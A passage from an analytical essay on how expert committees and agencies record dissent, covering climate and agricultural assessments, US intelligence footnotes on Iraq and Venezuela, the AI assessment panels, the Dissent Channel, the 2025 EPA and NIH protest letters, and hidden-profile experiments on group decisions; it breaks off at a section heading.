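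Later evidence has mostly favored the objectors. The European Medicines Agency's committee recommended refusing eteplirsen in 2018, and again when the company asked it to reconsider. In November 2025 Sarepta announced that a placebo-controlled trial of golodirsen and a third related drug had missed its main goal, measured by how fast boys climbed steps. The result gives some support to the reviewers' argument that a small rise in dystrophin was a poor guide to whether patients would benefit. It is only indirect evidence about eteplirsen, which is for boys with different mutations.

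### Whether publication flatters weak views

Many scientists dislike minority opinions because a separate document with two signatures can look as weighty as one with ten. CERRIE is their best example. Bramhall and Busby's figures were very hard to reconcile with the evidence, yet an Irish regulator had to examine their report alongside the official one. Campaigners and companies could also exploit a right to publish by getting one sympathetic person onto a committee and then quoting that person's dissent for years.

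Defenders can reply that leaving the opinion out did not keep it from the public in CERRIE's case, and that the number of signatures is a poor guide to quality. Radford was one of two dissenters on a committee of 22, and his curve has held up well. He differed from the CERRIE dissenters in how his claims fared against data, and readers can judge that only if someone publishes the claims and the tests together.

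This suggests a weakness in the Academy's rule, which protects dissenters by leaving their opinions unedited but doesn't require anyone to answer them. Readers of BEIR III learned about the problems with Rossi's graph because Radford, another dissenter, happened to write about them. If Radford had signed the main report, that criticism might never have appeared. A short signed reply from the majority, printed next to each minority opinion, would give readers the same help every time. It would also make the majority address good objections, which it can otherwise publish and ignore.

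The length of a dissent also matters. The CERRIE dissenters wrote a whole report, and few officials would have had time to compare it claim by claim with the committee's. If they had instead used a few pages to identify each disputed passage, give the evidence against it and state what result would change their minds, their colleagues would have found it harder to complain that the reasons were missing.

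## The case for one agreed text with reservations noted

A committee that publishes a minority opinion gives its readers two conclusions to choose between. Bodies that write for many governments usually try to avoid this by negotiating a single text. A party that still objects at the end can attach a reservation to the passage it rejects.

The argument for a single agreed text is mostly about what happens after publication. Once every government has accepted a sentence about the cause of global warming, none of them can easily dispute it at the next treaty negotiation. A report with a dozen signed opinions would let each delegation cite its favorite. Defenders also think that most expert disagreement is about how large or how likely something is, which a range of estimates or a stated level of confidence can express in a line. They therefore think only a flat refusal to accept the text needs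 a reservation, which can be short.

### How the climate panel approves a summary

The best-known procedure is that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists write the chapters of its reports and draft a summary for policymakers, which government delegates then approve line by line. Each sentence appears on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the scientists tell them whether a change would contradict the chapters. Small groups negotiate the hardest passages separately. The panel meets in private so that participants can speak freely, and as late as 2013 nobody had recorded a session, according to The Scientist's *Inside the IPCC*.

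The IPCC (2024) requires lead authors to record any view that is scientifically valid but cannot be reconciled with the consensus. Under a separate rule in the IPCC's principles, government delegates must do their best to reach consensus on a report, and if they fail, differing views "shall be explained and, upon request, recorded."

Governments seldom make that request, and most summaries contain no reservations. One exception is the 2007 summary on cutting emissions, where Austria objected to an estimate that nuclear power could supply 18 percent of the world's electricity in 2030. The footnote reads, in full, "Austria could not agree with this statement."

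Reservations are probably rare because an objecting delegation gains more by getting a sentence softened, which changes what every reader sees. A footnote leaves the sentence unchanged and marks the country as the holdout. A lack of reservations is therefore weak evidence of agreement, since objections may have changed the wording instead. Outsiders can trace some of these objections through the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service whose writers the panel allows into its sessions, but the summary does not record them.

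### Printed reservations in the 2008 agriculture assessment

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) was an attempt to do for farming what the IPCC does for climate. Governments disagreed too much about trade and genetically modified crops to resolve every dispute by rewording the text. In IAASTD's *Statement by Governments on Executive Summary*, 58 countries approved the summary, while Australia, Canada and the United States did not fully approve it and entered reservations in an annex.

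Australia wrote in IAASTD's *Reservations on Executive Summary* that it "cannot agree with all assertions and options in the report", but did not say which ones it rejected. Almost the same paragraph appears in IAASTD's *Reservations on Synthesis Report* and in the annex to the global report, IAASTD's *Agriculture at a Crossroads* (2009). In IAASTD's *Reservations on NAE Report*, which covers North America and Europe, Canada complained of "numerous areas of concern" about balance and policy suggestions. Reservations like these protect a government from being quoted as a supporter, but they give the authors nothing specific to answer. Britain attached a more useful note to a single passage, pointing out that "food sovereignty" had no internationally agreed definition, a problem that readers could check and authors could fix.

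Printing the reservations at least showed who objected. *The IAASTD Report*, by two of the assessment's lead authors (Ishii-Eiteman and Li Ching 2008), could therefore point out that only three governments had withheld approval. Under the IPCC's usual practice, those three might have won blander wording for everyone. But all three are large food exporters, so the assessment lacked support that would have mattered a good deal in trade talks.

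### Sea-level rise and the missing upper end

A more serious objection to consensus came from inside the IPCC. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist, had been a lead author of several of its reports. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the panel had already established the credibility of climate science, and that governments now needed to hear about "the more extreme possibilities that consensus may exclude or downplay." They also argued that the emphasis on expected outcomes fixed a few numbers in policymakers' minds.

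Their example was sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of 9 to 88 centimeters by 2100. Its 2007 report gave 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s, but this main range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, so it looked like better news than it was. Satellites had recently shown glaciers speeding up, but the computer models of the day could not reproduce this, and there was no agreed way to estimate the effect. The report's summary disclosed the omission and stated that faster ice flow might add another 10 to 20 centimeters, and that a larger rise could not be excluded.

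An omission like this matters because unlikely outcomes can account for most of the expected damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coastal city faces a 95 percent chance of a half-meter rise that would cost it $1 billion, and a 5 percent chance of a two-meter rise that would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $5.95 billion (0.95 × $1 billion + 0.05 × $100 billion), and about 84 percent of it comes from the two-meter rise. A planner who saw only the likely range would build a sea wall too low for that rise.

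*A closer look at the IPCC report*, a 2008 letter to the journal Science, called several of Oppenheimer and colleagues' statements misleading and rejected the idea that a premature drive for consensus had led the report to understate the risk. The letter is partly right, because a careful reader of the 2007 summary would have found the warning. But officials copy ranges into planning documents and leave out the caveats. Reservations would not have helped, since only governments can enter them and the people who feared a larger rise were mostly scientists.

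Later reports moved much closer to what the critics wanted. The next one raised the estimates by about 60 percent, according to Skeptical Science's *Vision Prize*. The 2021 report went further, putting the likely rise by 2100 at up to about one meter if emissions are very high and adding, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two meters "cannot be ruled out". The science of ice sheets had also improved, so the criticism may not fully explain the change. The 2021 wording shows that a consensus text can include an extreme possibility without agreement on its probability, as long as the authors agree that they cannot exclude it.

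### What it means to take a footnote

In US intelligence, an agency that puts its disagreement on record "takes a footnote". The National Intelligence Council drafts an estimate on behalf of all the agencies, and their representatives review it together. An agency that rejects a judgment can insist on stating its own view under its own name. These notes were once literal footnotes but may now be a paragraph or a box. An agency has its own analysts and normally gives its reasons, so readers can learn much more from its footnote than they could from Austria's.

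### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

As Congress prepared to vote on war with Iraq, the U.S. Intelligence Community's report *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) concluded that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. Much of the case rested on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

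The Energy Department, which was responsible for centrifuge development in the United States, thought the tubes were more likely meant for conventional weapons. Analysts at the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research accepted Energy's technical judgment, and they also did not think the evidence made a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons program. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) described what followed as a vote among roughly ten agencies, in which Energy had only one vote despite its centrifuge expertise, and the CIA won because several of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies sided with it.

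The Department of Energy rejected the main physical evidence, the tubes, yet the archive entry for its *Iraq* (2002) notes that its intelligence office went along with the view that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. In its *Case Study*, the presidential WMD Commission, which later studied the failure, reported one explanation it had heard: the department had not wanted to say, just before a war, that Iraq was not rebuilding. If that is right, the department was candid in its footnote about the tubes but less candid about whether Iraq was reviving the program.

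Both objections to the nuclear judgment were easy to find. The Parliament of Australia's *A Comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces Energy's dissent, which appeared in parentheses directly after the majority's view of the tubes. The opening paragraph of the key judgments referred readers to the State Department's alternative view at the end of that section. A third objection was harder to find. State's analysts also considered reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but the estimate put this objection in a box about the tubes, some 60 pages from the passage on uranium. Several analysts told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the agencies had produced the estimate unusually fast, and such mistakes are more likely when people work in haste.

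According to the National Journal (2006), President Bush received a one-page summary in early October 2002 which stated that the Energy and State departments thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. About three months later, he cited the tubes in his State of the Union address as part of an Iraqi effort to build a nuclear weapon, according to Mother Jones. Democracy Now! (2004), summarizing a New York Times investigation, reported that Condoleezza Rice, Donald Rumsfeld and Colin Powell also knew about the conflicting intelligence.

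Other readers knew less about the dissents. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past the estimate's five-page summary. The version released to the public in October 2002 mentioned that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not reveal that these included the government's own centrifuge experts. The White House did not publish the key judgments, with the dissents, until July 2003, when it was defending its case for war against criticism (CBS News' *WMD War Heats Up* (2003) covered the release). A senior official told reporters at the time that Bush and Rice had not read the footnotes in a 90-page document. That may explain the uranium claim, but it does not excuse the claim about the tubes, because the dissent on the tubes was in the one-page summary.

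Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found that it had not restarted its nuclear program and that the tubes were for rockets. State's analysts were right about this but, like the majority, wrongly believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Air Force intelligence correctly doubted, in its own footnote, that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread such weapons. On both the tubes and the drones, the agency that knew most about the hardware dissented, so a reader would have done better to weigh footnotes by expertise than to count agencies.

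The National Intelligence Council described its new rules in its 2007 estimates on Iraq and Iran. Agencies that collect intelligence now had to submit formal assessments of how credible their sources were. Each estimate explained terms such as "we judge" and distinguished how likely something was from how confident the analysts were. The council also said it was trying to explain the reasons for disagreements between agencies and to display them prominently in the key judgments. A 2004 law had made the new Director of National Intelligence responsible for ensuring that agencies carried out alternative analysis, a kind of assigned dissent.

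These rules would probably have kept the misplaced sentence about uranium from being overlooked. They would have made little difference in the dispute over the tubes, because the president and his advisers preferred the majority's view and already knew that Energy and State disagreed with it.

### The April 2025 memorandum on Venezuela

In 2025 the Trump administration was deporting alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, under the Alien Enemies Act, arguing that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, controlled the gang. The National Intelligence Council examined the claim in two memoranda, which are less elaborate than a full estimate, and concluded both times that the gang most likely did not operate on the government's orders. In the second, dated April 7, the council acknowledged that some members of the regime might tolerate or work with the gang (Michigan Public (2025)).

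The FBI partly disagreed. According to Common Dreams, its analysts accepted the overall assessment but thought that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate to the United States and used them as proxies in other countries. CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request* explains that the FBI relied on interviews with detained Venezuelan migrants. The other agencies knew about the interviews but discounted them because the migrants had an incentive to provide incriminating information. This is close to how a reservation should work, because the FBI accepted most of the text, limited its dispute to one claim, and relied on evidence that other specialists could weigh.

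The problems came from officials above the council. After the first memorandum, Joe Kent, chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, asked for "rewriting" so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which obtained the April version through a records request, noted that the apparent rewrite confirmed the original conclusion. In May, Gabbard removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Critics linked the removals to the memorandum. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence.

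Whatever the reason, the officials who lost their posts had led the body that wrote the majority text, while the recorded dissent leaned toward the president's position. Rules against reprisal usually protect dissenters, but they offer less protection to the people who wrote the agreed text when their superiors dislike it.

Each side in the deportation cases also favored a different document. In June 2025, lawyers for the detainees asked to add the council's memorandum to the record (ACLU, *Petitioners-Appellants' Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record*, 2025). They complained that the government had relied heavily on a separate FBI assessment without giving the court the memorandum, which contradicted it. A footnote in an agreed text reaches the reader together with the majority's view, but that advantage disappears when an agency also issues its view separately.

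### The two international assessments of AI

The *International AI Safety Report* and the reports of a new United Nations panel are both meant to give governments a common account of the evidence on AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel.

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the contributing experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Governments do not approve the report line by line, so they have no occasion to enter reservations.

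The report states disagreement in the text instead. Computer Weekly notes that it gives two opposing expectations for employment: new jobs will offset the losses, or widespread use of AI will significantly reduce both employment and wages. It also cautions that experts' views on how likely people are to lose control of AI systems vary widely, according to Inside Privacy. That is honest, but "vary widely" could describe an evenly divided field or one with a few outliers. The 1980 radiation committee was more helpful to its readers because it printed the number of deaths that each disputed curve implied.

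The UN panel has an explicit duty to describe disagreement, but no rule on how a member records a dissent. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the panel with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, and did not include such a rule. Earlier that year, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a separate advisory council that could add dissenting footnotes to the panel's report and change the report's wording by a two-thirds vote. The resolution did not create one. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed (Euronews, 2026).

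The members had less than five months to write their first report. The panel's other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told the Assembly in June that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and that governments would therefore receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling." Oppenheimer and colleagues had made a similar complaint about the IPCC. Britain's delegate asked how the panel dealt with disagreement. Ressa replied that "dissent stays visible" and that any member could challenge the language, add evidence or record that they could not support a particular wording (UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026)).

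The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every point, and claims "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". The report has no annex of reservations, so a member's disagreement is hard to see in the published text. It may stay visible to the other members, who could read the drafts and attend the meetings of every working group.

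Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, accuse the panel of smoothing over disagreement it was supposed to document. The charge is too strong for the passages on economics, which set out forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1 percent over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. They also contrast American data, which show relative job losses of roughly 15 percent among young workers in AI-exposed occupations, with Danish data that show almost no effect.

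The critics have a stronger argument about the members themselves. Ressa's remark implies that some of them would have signed something more alarming. In a group of 40, others probably wanted something milder and would not have accepted a stronger text. A minister reading the report cannot tell how many members were on each side, or which sentences they disputed. A few short reservations with reasons would make this clear, though some members might hesitate to sign one if it would displease their government or employer.

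Tucker and colleagues want the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to publish its threshold for consensus and its method of handling minority positions. The panel could do so fairly soon. Its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*.

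## The argument that official channels absorb dissent

The case for each form of formal dissent described so far assumes that objectors do better by using the official route than by keeping quiet, resigning or calling a reporter. Skeptics think the organization often benefits more than the objectors do, because people who might have made trouble outside it use a harmless internal process instead.

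### How officials neutralized the doubters on Vietnam

The classic description comes from James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who served in the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen* (1968), he asked what had become of the officials who doubted the war. Their superiors shut some of them out as the subject became more sensitive. Thomson called what happened to those who stayed "the domestication of dissenters."

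George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed escalation, and colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and invited him to speak from time to time. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right and let the others feel that they had given his side a full hearing, while the escalation continued. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Thomson admitted how much he too had enjoyed being his boss's "favorite dove."

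Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap. Officials in Washington depend on a reputation for being effective, which they put at risk by fighting the prevailing policy. They are therefore tempted to give way on today's decision to keep their influence over the next one. The same reasoning discourages resignation, because someone who leaves can no longer prevent even small mistakes. But it applies equally to every later decision, so an official who follows it may never find the right moment to fight.

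Thomson was one participant writing from memory, and he conceded that the war might have grown faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner. Dissent that slows a bad policy is hard to see in the record. But his account of 1964 supports the harsher reading, because years of polite hearings had not given Johnson a workable alternative. When Johnson asked his advisers for a wide range of options, they gave him one serious option, bombing North Vietnam, and two that no president would choose.

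### Gurman's history of the Dissent Channel

The historian Hannah Gurman argues that the State Department made containing dissent a formal procedure. Writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2011), she called the Dissent Channel "a form of public relations" through which Nixon and later presidents tried to look tolerant. She thought its failure to change policy reflected how well it quelled dissent in a way the public could support. The Foreign Service Journal (2013) quotes her comparison of the channel to a steam valve, which lets officers vent as long as their dissent stays inside the department.

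An officer angry enough to resign might write a message instead. The department would reply courteously, and she would feel that she had done her duty and been heard. The department could tell Congress and the press that it welcomes dissent. If she then thought of going public, her colleagues could ask why she wouldn't accept an answer from the procedure she chose.

Experiments suggest that part of this argument is psychologically realistic. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley gave students a task and a work goal. They asked some students for their views before setting the goal, asked others only after announcing it, and never asked the rest. Students who were asked beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but even those asked too late to change the goal rated it as fairer than those who were never asked did. A student with a work goal has much less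 at stake than a diplomat who thinks a war is wrong, so the effect may be weaker when the stakes are high.

Gurman's evidence about motive is weaker than her evidence about results. The historian Offenbach, in a generally admiring review, noted that she cited nothing from Nixon's presidential archives and did not establish what part Nixon played in creating the channel. William Macomber, the department's head of management, seems to have been more directly involved. A channel can also end up containing dissent even if nobody designed it to.

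It is unclear how much dissent the State Department's Dissent Channel kept from becoming public. The Foreign Service Journal (2017) argued that the channel would not have prevented the 1970 letter on Cambodia, because the signers shared a nationwide anger. The mass messages of 2016, 2017 and 2025 all leaked. The yearly counts also fit poorly with the steam-valve theory. By the Journal's 2011 tally, officers sent one message in 2002, while the government was preparing for war in Iraq, and seven in 2003. If the channel had been diverting many opponents of the war from public protest, it should have received more messages. Most opponents probably said nothing officially.

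### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave a more general account of why polite objections fail. People who are unhappy with an organization can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers listen to complaints more carefully when they fear the complainer will leave. The force of that threat depends roughly on how likely the person is to leave and how much harm the departure would do.

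Resigning is hard for many experts in safety-critical work. The United States has only one foreign service, and an engineer who specializes in licensing reactors may have few other potential employers. Managers know this, so they can discount an implied threat to leave.

Sometimes exit does the organization no harm. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which kept running badly although its customers could switch to trucks. The government covered its losses, and the customers who switched were the ones most likely to have demanded improvements. Something similar may have happened at the State Department. A retired officer whom AFSA quotes counted 266 resignations from the Foreign Service in 1968, 80 percent of them by junior officers. Not all of them left because of Vietnam, but to the extent that they did, the department lost critics without changing its policy.

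Hirschman drew on Thomson's article to argue that once a dissenter accepts an official role, colleagues can predict the objection and discount it in advance. In his view, the dissenter also gives up their strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

Some former officers agree, including one who wrote in the Journal in 2013 that resigning had been a more effective way to dissent than using the channel. But the diplomats who resigned over the Iraq War did not stop it either, and their departure left fewer people inside to argue about how to conduct it. Hirschman's theory does not favor resigning in every case, but it does imply that a channel is weakest in organizations whose members have nowhere else to go, which are often the ones that most need a channel.

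### Why most people never file an objection

The absorption argument applies only to people who voice their dissent. Other critics of formal procedures worry more about people who see a problem and keep quiet, or who no longer see it as a problem. These critics think an organization's climate matters more than its rules.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how engineers stopped seeing damage to the shuttle boosters' O-rings as a problem. They found damage after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, analyzed it, decided that the joint still had enough margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, although the original design had allowed for none. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The engineers were following NASA's rules, and some who opposed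 Challenger's last launch had helped justify earlier flights. For much of that period, a dissent procedure would have made little difference because few people objected.

Amy Edmondson, an organizational researcher, studies people who do see a problem. She defined psychological safety as a shared belief among team members that it is safe to take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, members of teams with more psychological safety were more likely to discuss errors and ask for help.

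*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), an earlier study by Edmondson, suggests that counts of objections can mislead. Investigators recorded drug errors in eight hospital units while Edmondson surveyed the staff about their managers and colleagues. Error rates differed about tenfold between units. Units with better-rated managers had more recorded errors, probably because their staff were more willing to report them. Eight units are too few to prove much, but by the same logic, a rise in formal objections after a new director arrives may mean that people trust the director.

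Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 percent had at least once said nothing to a boss about a matter they thought important. The most common reason, given by 30 percent, was fear that others would think badly of them. Gurman found the same fear among diplomats, according to American Diplomacy's *The Dissent Papers* (2012), which quotes her view that dissent "posed a social risk." Ten of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees (25 percent) thought that speaking up would be useless, and nine (22.5 percent) feared retaliation. The two reasons were about equally common, yet most dissent procedures forbid retaliation and hardly any do much about futility. An organization that receives objections politely and ignores them will teach its staff that speaking up is useless.

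A good climate is not enough either. Thomson and Ball felt welcome at the meetings where they lost the argument. A friendly team can hear an engineer out and do nothing, and without a formal procedure, nobody has to write down why.

### Two agencies and two letters

In June 2025, staff at two American science agencies sent their leaders open letters of protest within three weeks of each other. The letters were not formal dissent, because staff sent them outside any official procedure, but the agencies' sharply different reactions make the two cases a useful test of the absorption argument.

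The first letter, 27 UNIHTED's *The Bethesda Declaration* (2025), went to Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research. Its original signers included more than 300 current and former NIH employees. The second, the *Declaration of Dissent* (2025), went to Lee Zeldin, who heads the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), with copies to congressional committees. It accused the administration of harmful deregulation, among other things.

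A letter from House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) reconstructs the EPA's response from released emails. On July 1, the day after the declaration appeared, the agency's ethics director wrote that the signers were "simply exercising their first amendment rights." On July 2 an agency lawyer, Nathanael Nichols, advised against any action that could look like retaliation. On July 3 the EPA put 139 signers on leave, and Zeldin announced a "ZERO tolerance policy" toward staff who unlawfully undermined the administration's agenda.

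Bogardus (2026) reported in *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite ‘legal risk’ warning* that the agency then searched signers' computers and email accounts. On August 28 Nichols repeated his warning. The next day the EPA fired two biologists from its laboratory in Duluth, Minnesota, although its own investigation had found that they had not used work resources to sign, according to the lawsuit described by Kaeding (2026) in *Former EPA staff sue over First Amendment firings*.

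Counts of the dismissals differ. The EPA's largest union estimated 15, plus more than 50 two-week suspensions without pay. The House Democrats gave a figure of at least 16, and a group of senators gave 20 in a letter released by Senator Van Hollen's office (2026). The EPA said it chose these people because they had "public-facing" roles, according to Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025).

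Six of them appealed in December 2025 to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes, and the case was still open in May 2026. Seven who had been on probation, and so could not appeal to the board, went to court around the start of July. In September the union sued as well. *EPA union sues management over contract termination* (Wagner, 2026) reports the union's allegation that the agency ended collective bargaining partly to make it easier to discipline the signers.

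Bhattacharya, by contrast, told reporters that the NIH letter contained "fundamental misconceptions" but that "respectful dissent in science is productive," according to Fortune (2025). He held a roundtable with signers that July, and most faced no punishment. The main exception was Jenna Norton, an organizer. NIH put her on leave in November without explanation, according to 27 UNIHTED's *NIH Program Officer Placed on Administrative Leave After Speaking Out* (2025). When NPR asked why, the health department called her a "radical leftist," Michigan Public reported. *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026), by PEER, a group that represents fired EPA workers, describes one NIH signer, evidently Norton, who returned after about six months of leave. PEER also reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency reinstated more than a dozen signers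 of a similar letter after eight months on leave.

NIH's response looks much like what the skeptics describe. The director praised dissent and met the dissenters. Government Executive's *A year after sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that when some of them published new criticisms in June 2026, a department spokesperson cited that meeting as a sign of openness. In their one-year update, *The Bethesda Declaration*, Adams, Anjos Breeden and colleagues say the director "largely ignored" what they had told him.

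But absorbing the dissent should also have reduced the pressure, and it did not do so among the organizers. The update had 74 authors, 35 of them anonymous, and was harsher than the original. The meeting may have satisfied some of the other signers, who eventually numbered more than 600, but nobody seems to have asked them.

The declaration's influence on policy is just as hard to establish. NIH has restored thousands of canceled grants, often because a court ordered it to. It also began letting researchers request money to close down terminated studies in an orderly way. Dissent can sometimes produce narrow, practical changes like this one, but the timing alone cannot show that the declaration produced it.

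The EPA suppressed dissent, which brought the lawsuits and publicity that Nichols had predicted. If the skeptics are right, NIH found a less damaging way to keep its policies. The comparison is only suggestive, since the agencies have different leaders, work and grievances.

### What a record is worth later

Defenders of formal channels reply that the skeptics judge too soon, because courts, inquiries and successors can still use an objection that the people in charge ignored. Thomas Boyatt, who lost the Cyprus desk after dissenting, argued in The Foreign Service Journal's *What If I Disagree* (2011) that dissent inside a bureaucracy must be institutionalized to be effective. Support from someone who suffered for using the channel deserves some weight, though it is weak evidence about the people his removal frightened off.

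Nichols's email failed completely in July 2025, but it shows how a record can be used later. Reporters obtained it, and in 2026 lawyers for the fired employees called it "completely damning" for the agency. House Democrats compared it with Zeldin's testimony that he had acted "on the advice of counsel." The EPA answered that the email was preliminary staff-level advice about litigation risk and did not predict that the agency would lose.

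The agency also said that it should never have released the email, which it considered privileged. It had blacked out the advice in an earlier release, so the record became useful through what the agency regards as a mistake. Congress also had trouble getting Boyatt's memo. When a House committee under Otis Pike asked for it in the 1970s, the State Department offered a summary that blended it with other people's views. According to The Foreign Service Journal, Pike complained that nobody could tell whether an opinion came "from the doorman or the ambassador."

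The defenders' reply is therefore right about records that someone outside the chain of command can get, but much weaker when the officials who rejected the objection also control the file. Giving an inspector general a copy of each objection and reply on the day of the decision would take little effort and fix much of this problem.

### Telling absorption from influence

Resignations and leaks might fall after an organization opens a dissent channel whether the channel influences decisions or only calms people down, so comparing the numbers before and after can't settle the argument. The two explanations differ on what happens to objectors who lose.

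Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 percent of the experts who strongly oppose a decision resign or go public without a channel. If a new channel works by letting dissenters influence decisions, that rate should drop among people whose objections changed something and stay near 20 percent among people who got an empty reply. If the rate drops to 5 percent in both groups, the channel is pacifying people.

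A good reply may also persuade an objector that she was wrong, which is not absorption. An anonymous survey some months later could distinguish persuasion from absorption by asking objectors whether they still think the decision is dangerous. People who choose to use a channel may also be more loyal to begin with, so it would help to compare offices that introduced channels at different times.

Researchers could use documents to test the other half of the question, both by comparing drafts and by asking experts who don't know the outcome whether each reply answers the objector's reasons. None of the agencies discussed here seems to have published such a study. The NRC could do much of it with existing records, because its non-concurrence forms show how each objection ended and its personnel records show who left.

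## Whether real dissent improves decisions more than assigned dissent

George Ball's objections to the Vietnam War were sincere, but his colleagues treated him as the in-house devil's advocate. Whether that label weakened his argument matters to any organization that wants criticism. If a devil's advocate or a red team improves decisions as much as a sincere objector does, managers can appoint critics and have less need to protect dissenters. But an organization that frightens its real dissenters into silence can't replace them with assigned ones if sincerity matters.

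### The hidden-profile task

Much of the evidence comes from the hidden-profile task, in which each member of a group holds part of the evidence and the right answer appears only when they put the parts together. Suppose three engineers have to choose between two valves. Valve A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and valve B has three strengths and six weaknesses, so A is better. All three engineers know A's weaknesses and B's strengths. Each also knows two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses that the others have not heard about. (The numbers follow an example about job candidates in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*.)

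Each engineer counts two strengths and three weaknesses for A, and three strengths and two weaknesses for B, so all three would vote for B. Talking makes things worse if they discuss only what they all know, because those facts include no strengths of A and no weaknesses of B. But if one engineer tells the other two everything she knows, each of them will count four strengths and three weaknesses for A, and three strengths and four weaknesses for B, so both should switch to A.

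Groups often miss the best option when their members hold different facts. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the classic experiment in 1985. When every member had all the facts, 83 percent of groups chose the best option, but only 18 percent did when the facts were divided, according to *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006). A later meta-analysis of 65 studies, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts. People tend to compare preferences and settle on the popular one before they have discussed the evidence. They also bring up shared facts more often, since more people can mention them, and repeat the facts that support their own favorite.

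Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, but their divided groups did no better than the others (12 percent correct, against 24 percent). However, they tried to create disagreement by giving group members conflicting facts, and at most 15 of their 57 groups ended up with the intended mix of opinions.

### Disagreement when nobody starts out right

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping people by the opinions they actually held. They asked 447 students to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But in most groups, each student saw only part of this information, which made the best candidate look slightly worse than the rest. The students studied their sheets for 25 minutes, wrote down a choice and handed everything in. The experimenters then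 put them in groups of three, told them that one candidate was clearly the best, and asked for a unanimous decision.

| What members thought before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 | 62% |
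| Had all the facts from the start | 19 of 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when no group member initially preferred the best candidate. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71 percent of the facts, compared with 54 percent. While arguing about inferior candidates, the groups that disagreed also brought up facts about the best one. One group whose members agreed from the start mentioned no facts; they compared preferences and picked the candidate they all liked.

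This finding is weaker than it looks. The difference between 7 and 26 percent only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044) and is based on 14 successful groups. About three quarters of the groups with only mistaken dissenters still chose badly. The jump to 62 percent is more convincing, but the experimenters could not randomly assign students to prefer the best candidate. The students who preferred that candidate may also have been better judges. All the students gave their own opinions, so the experiment can't show whether a role-player would have done as well.

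### Sincere dissenters against role-players

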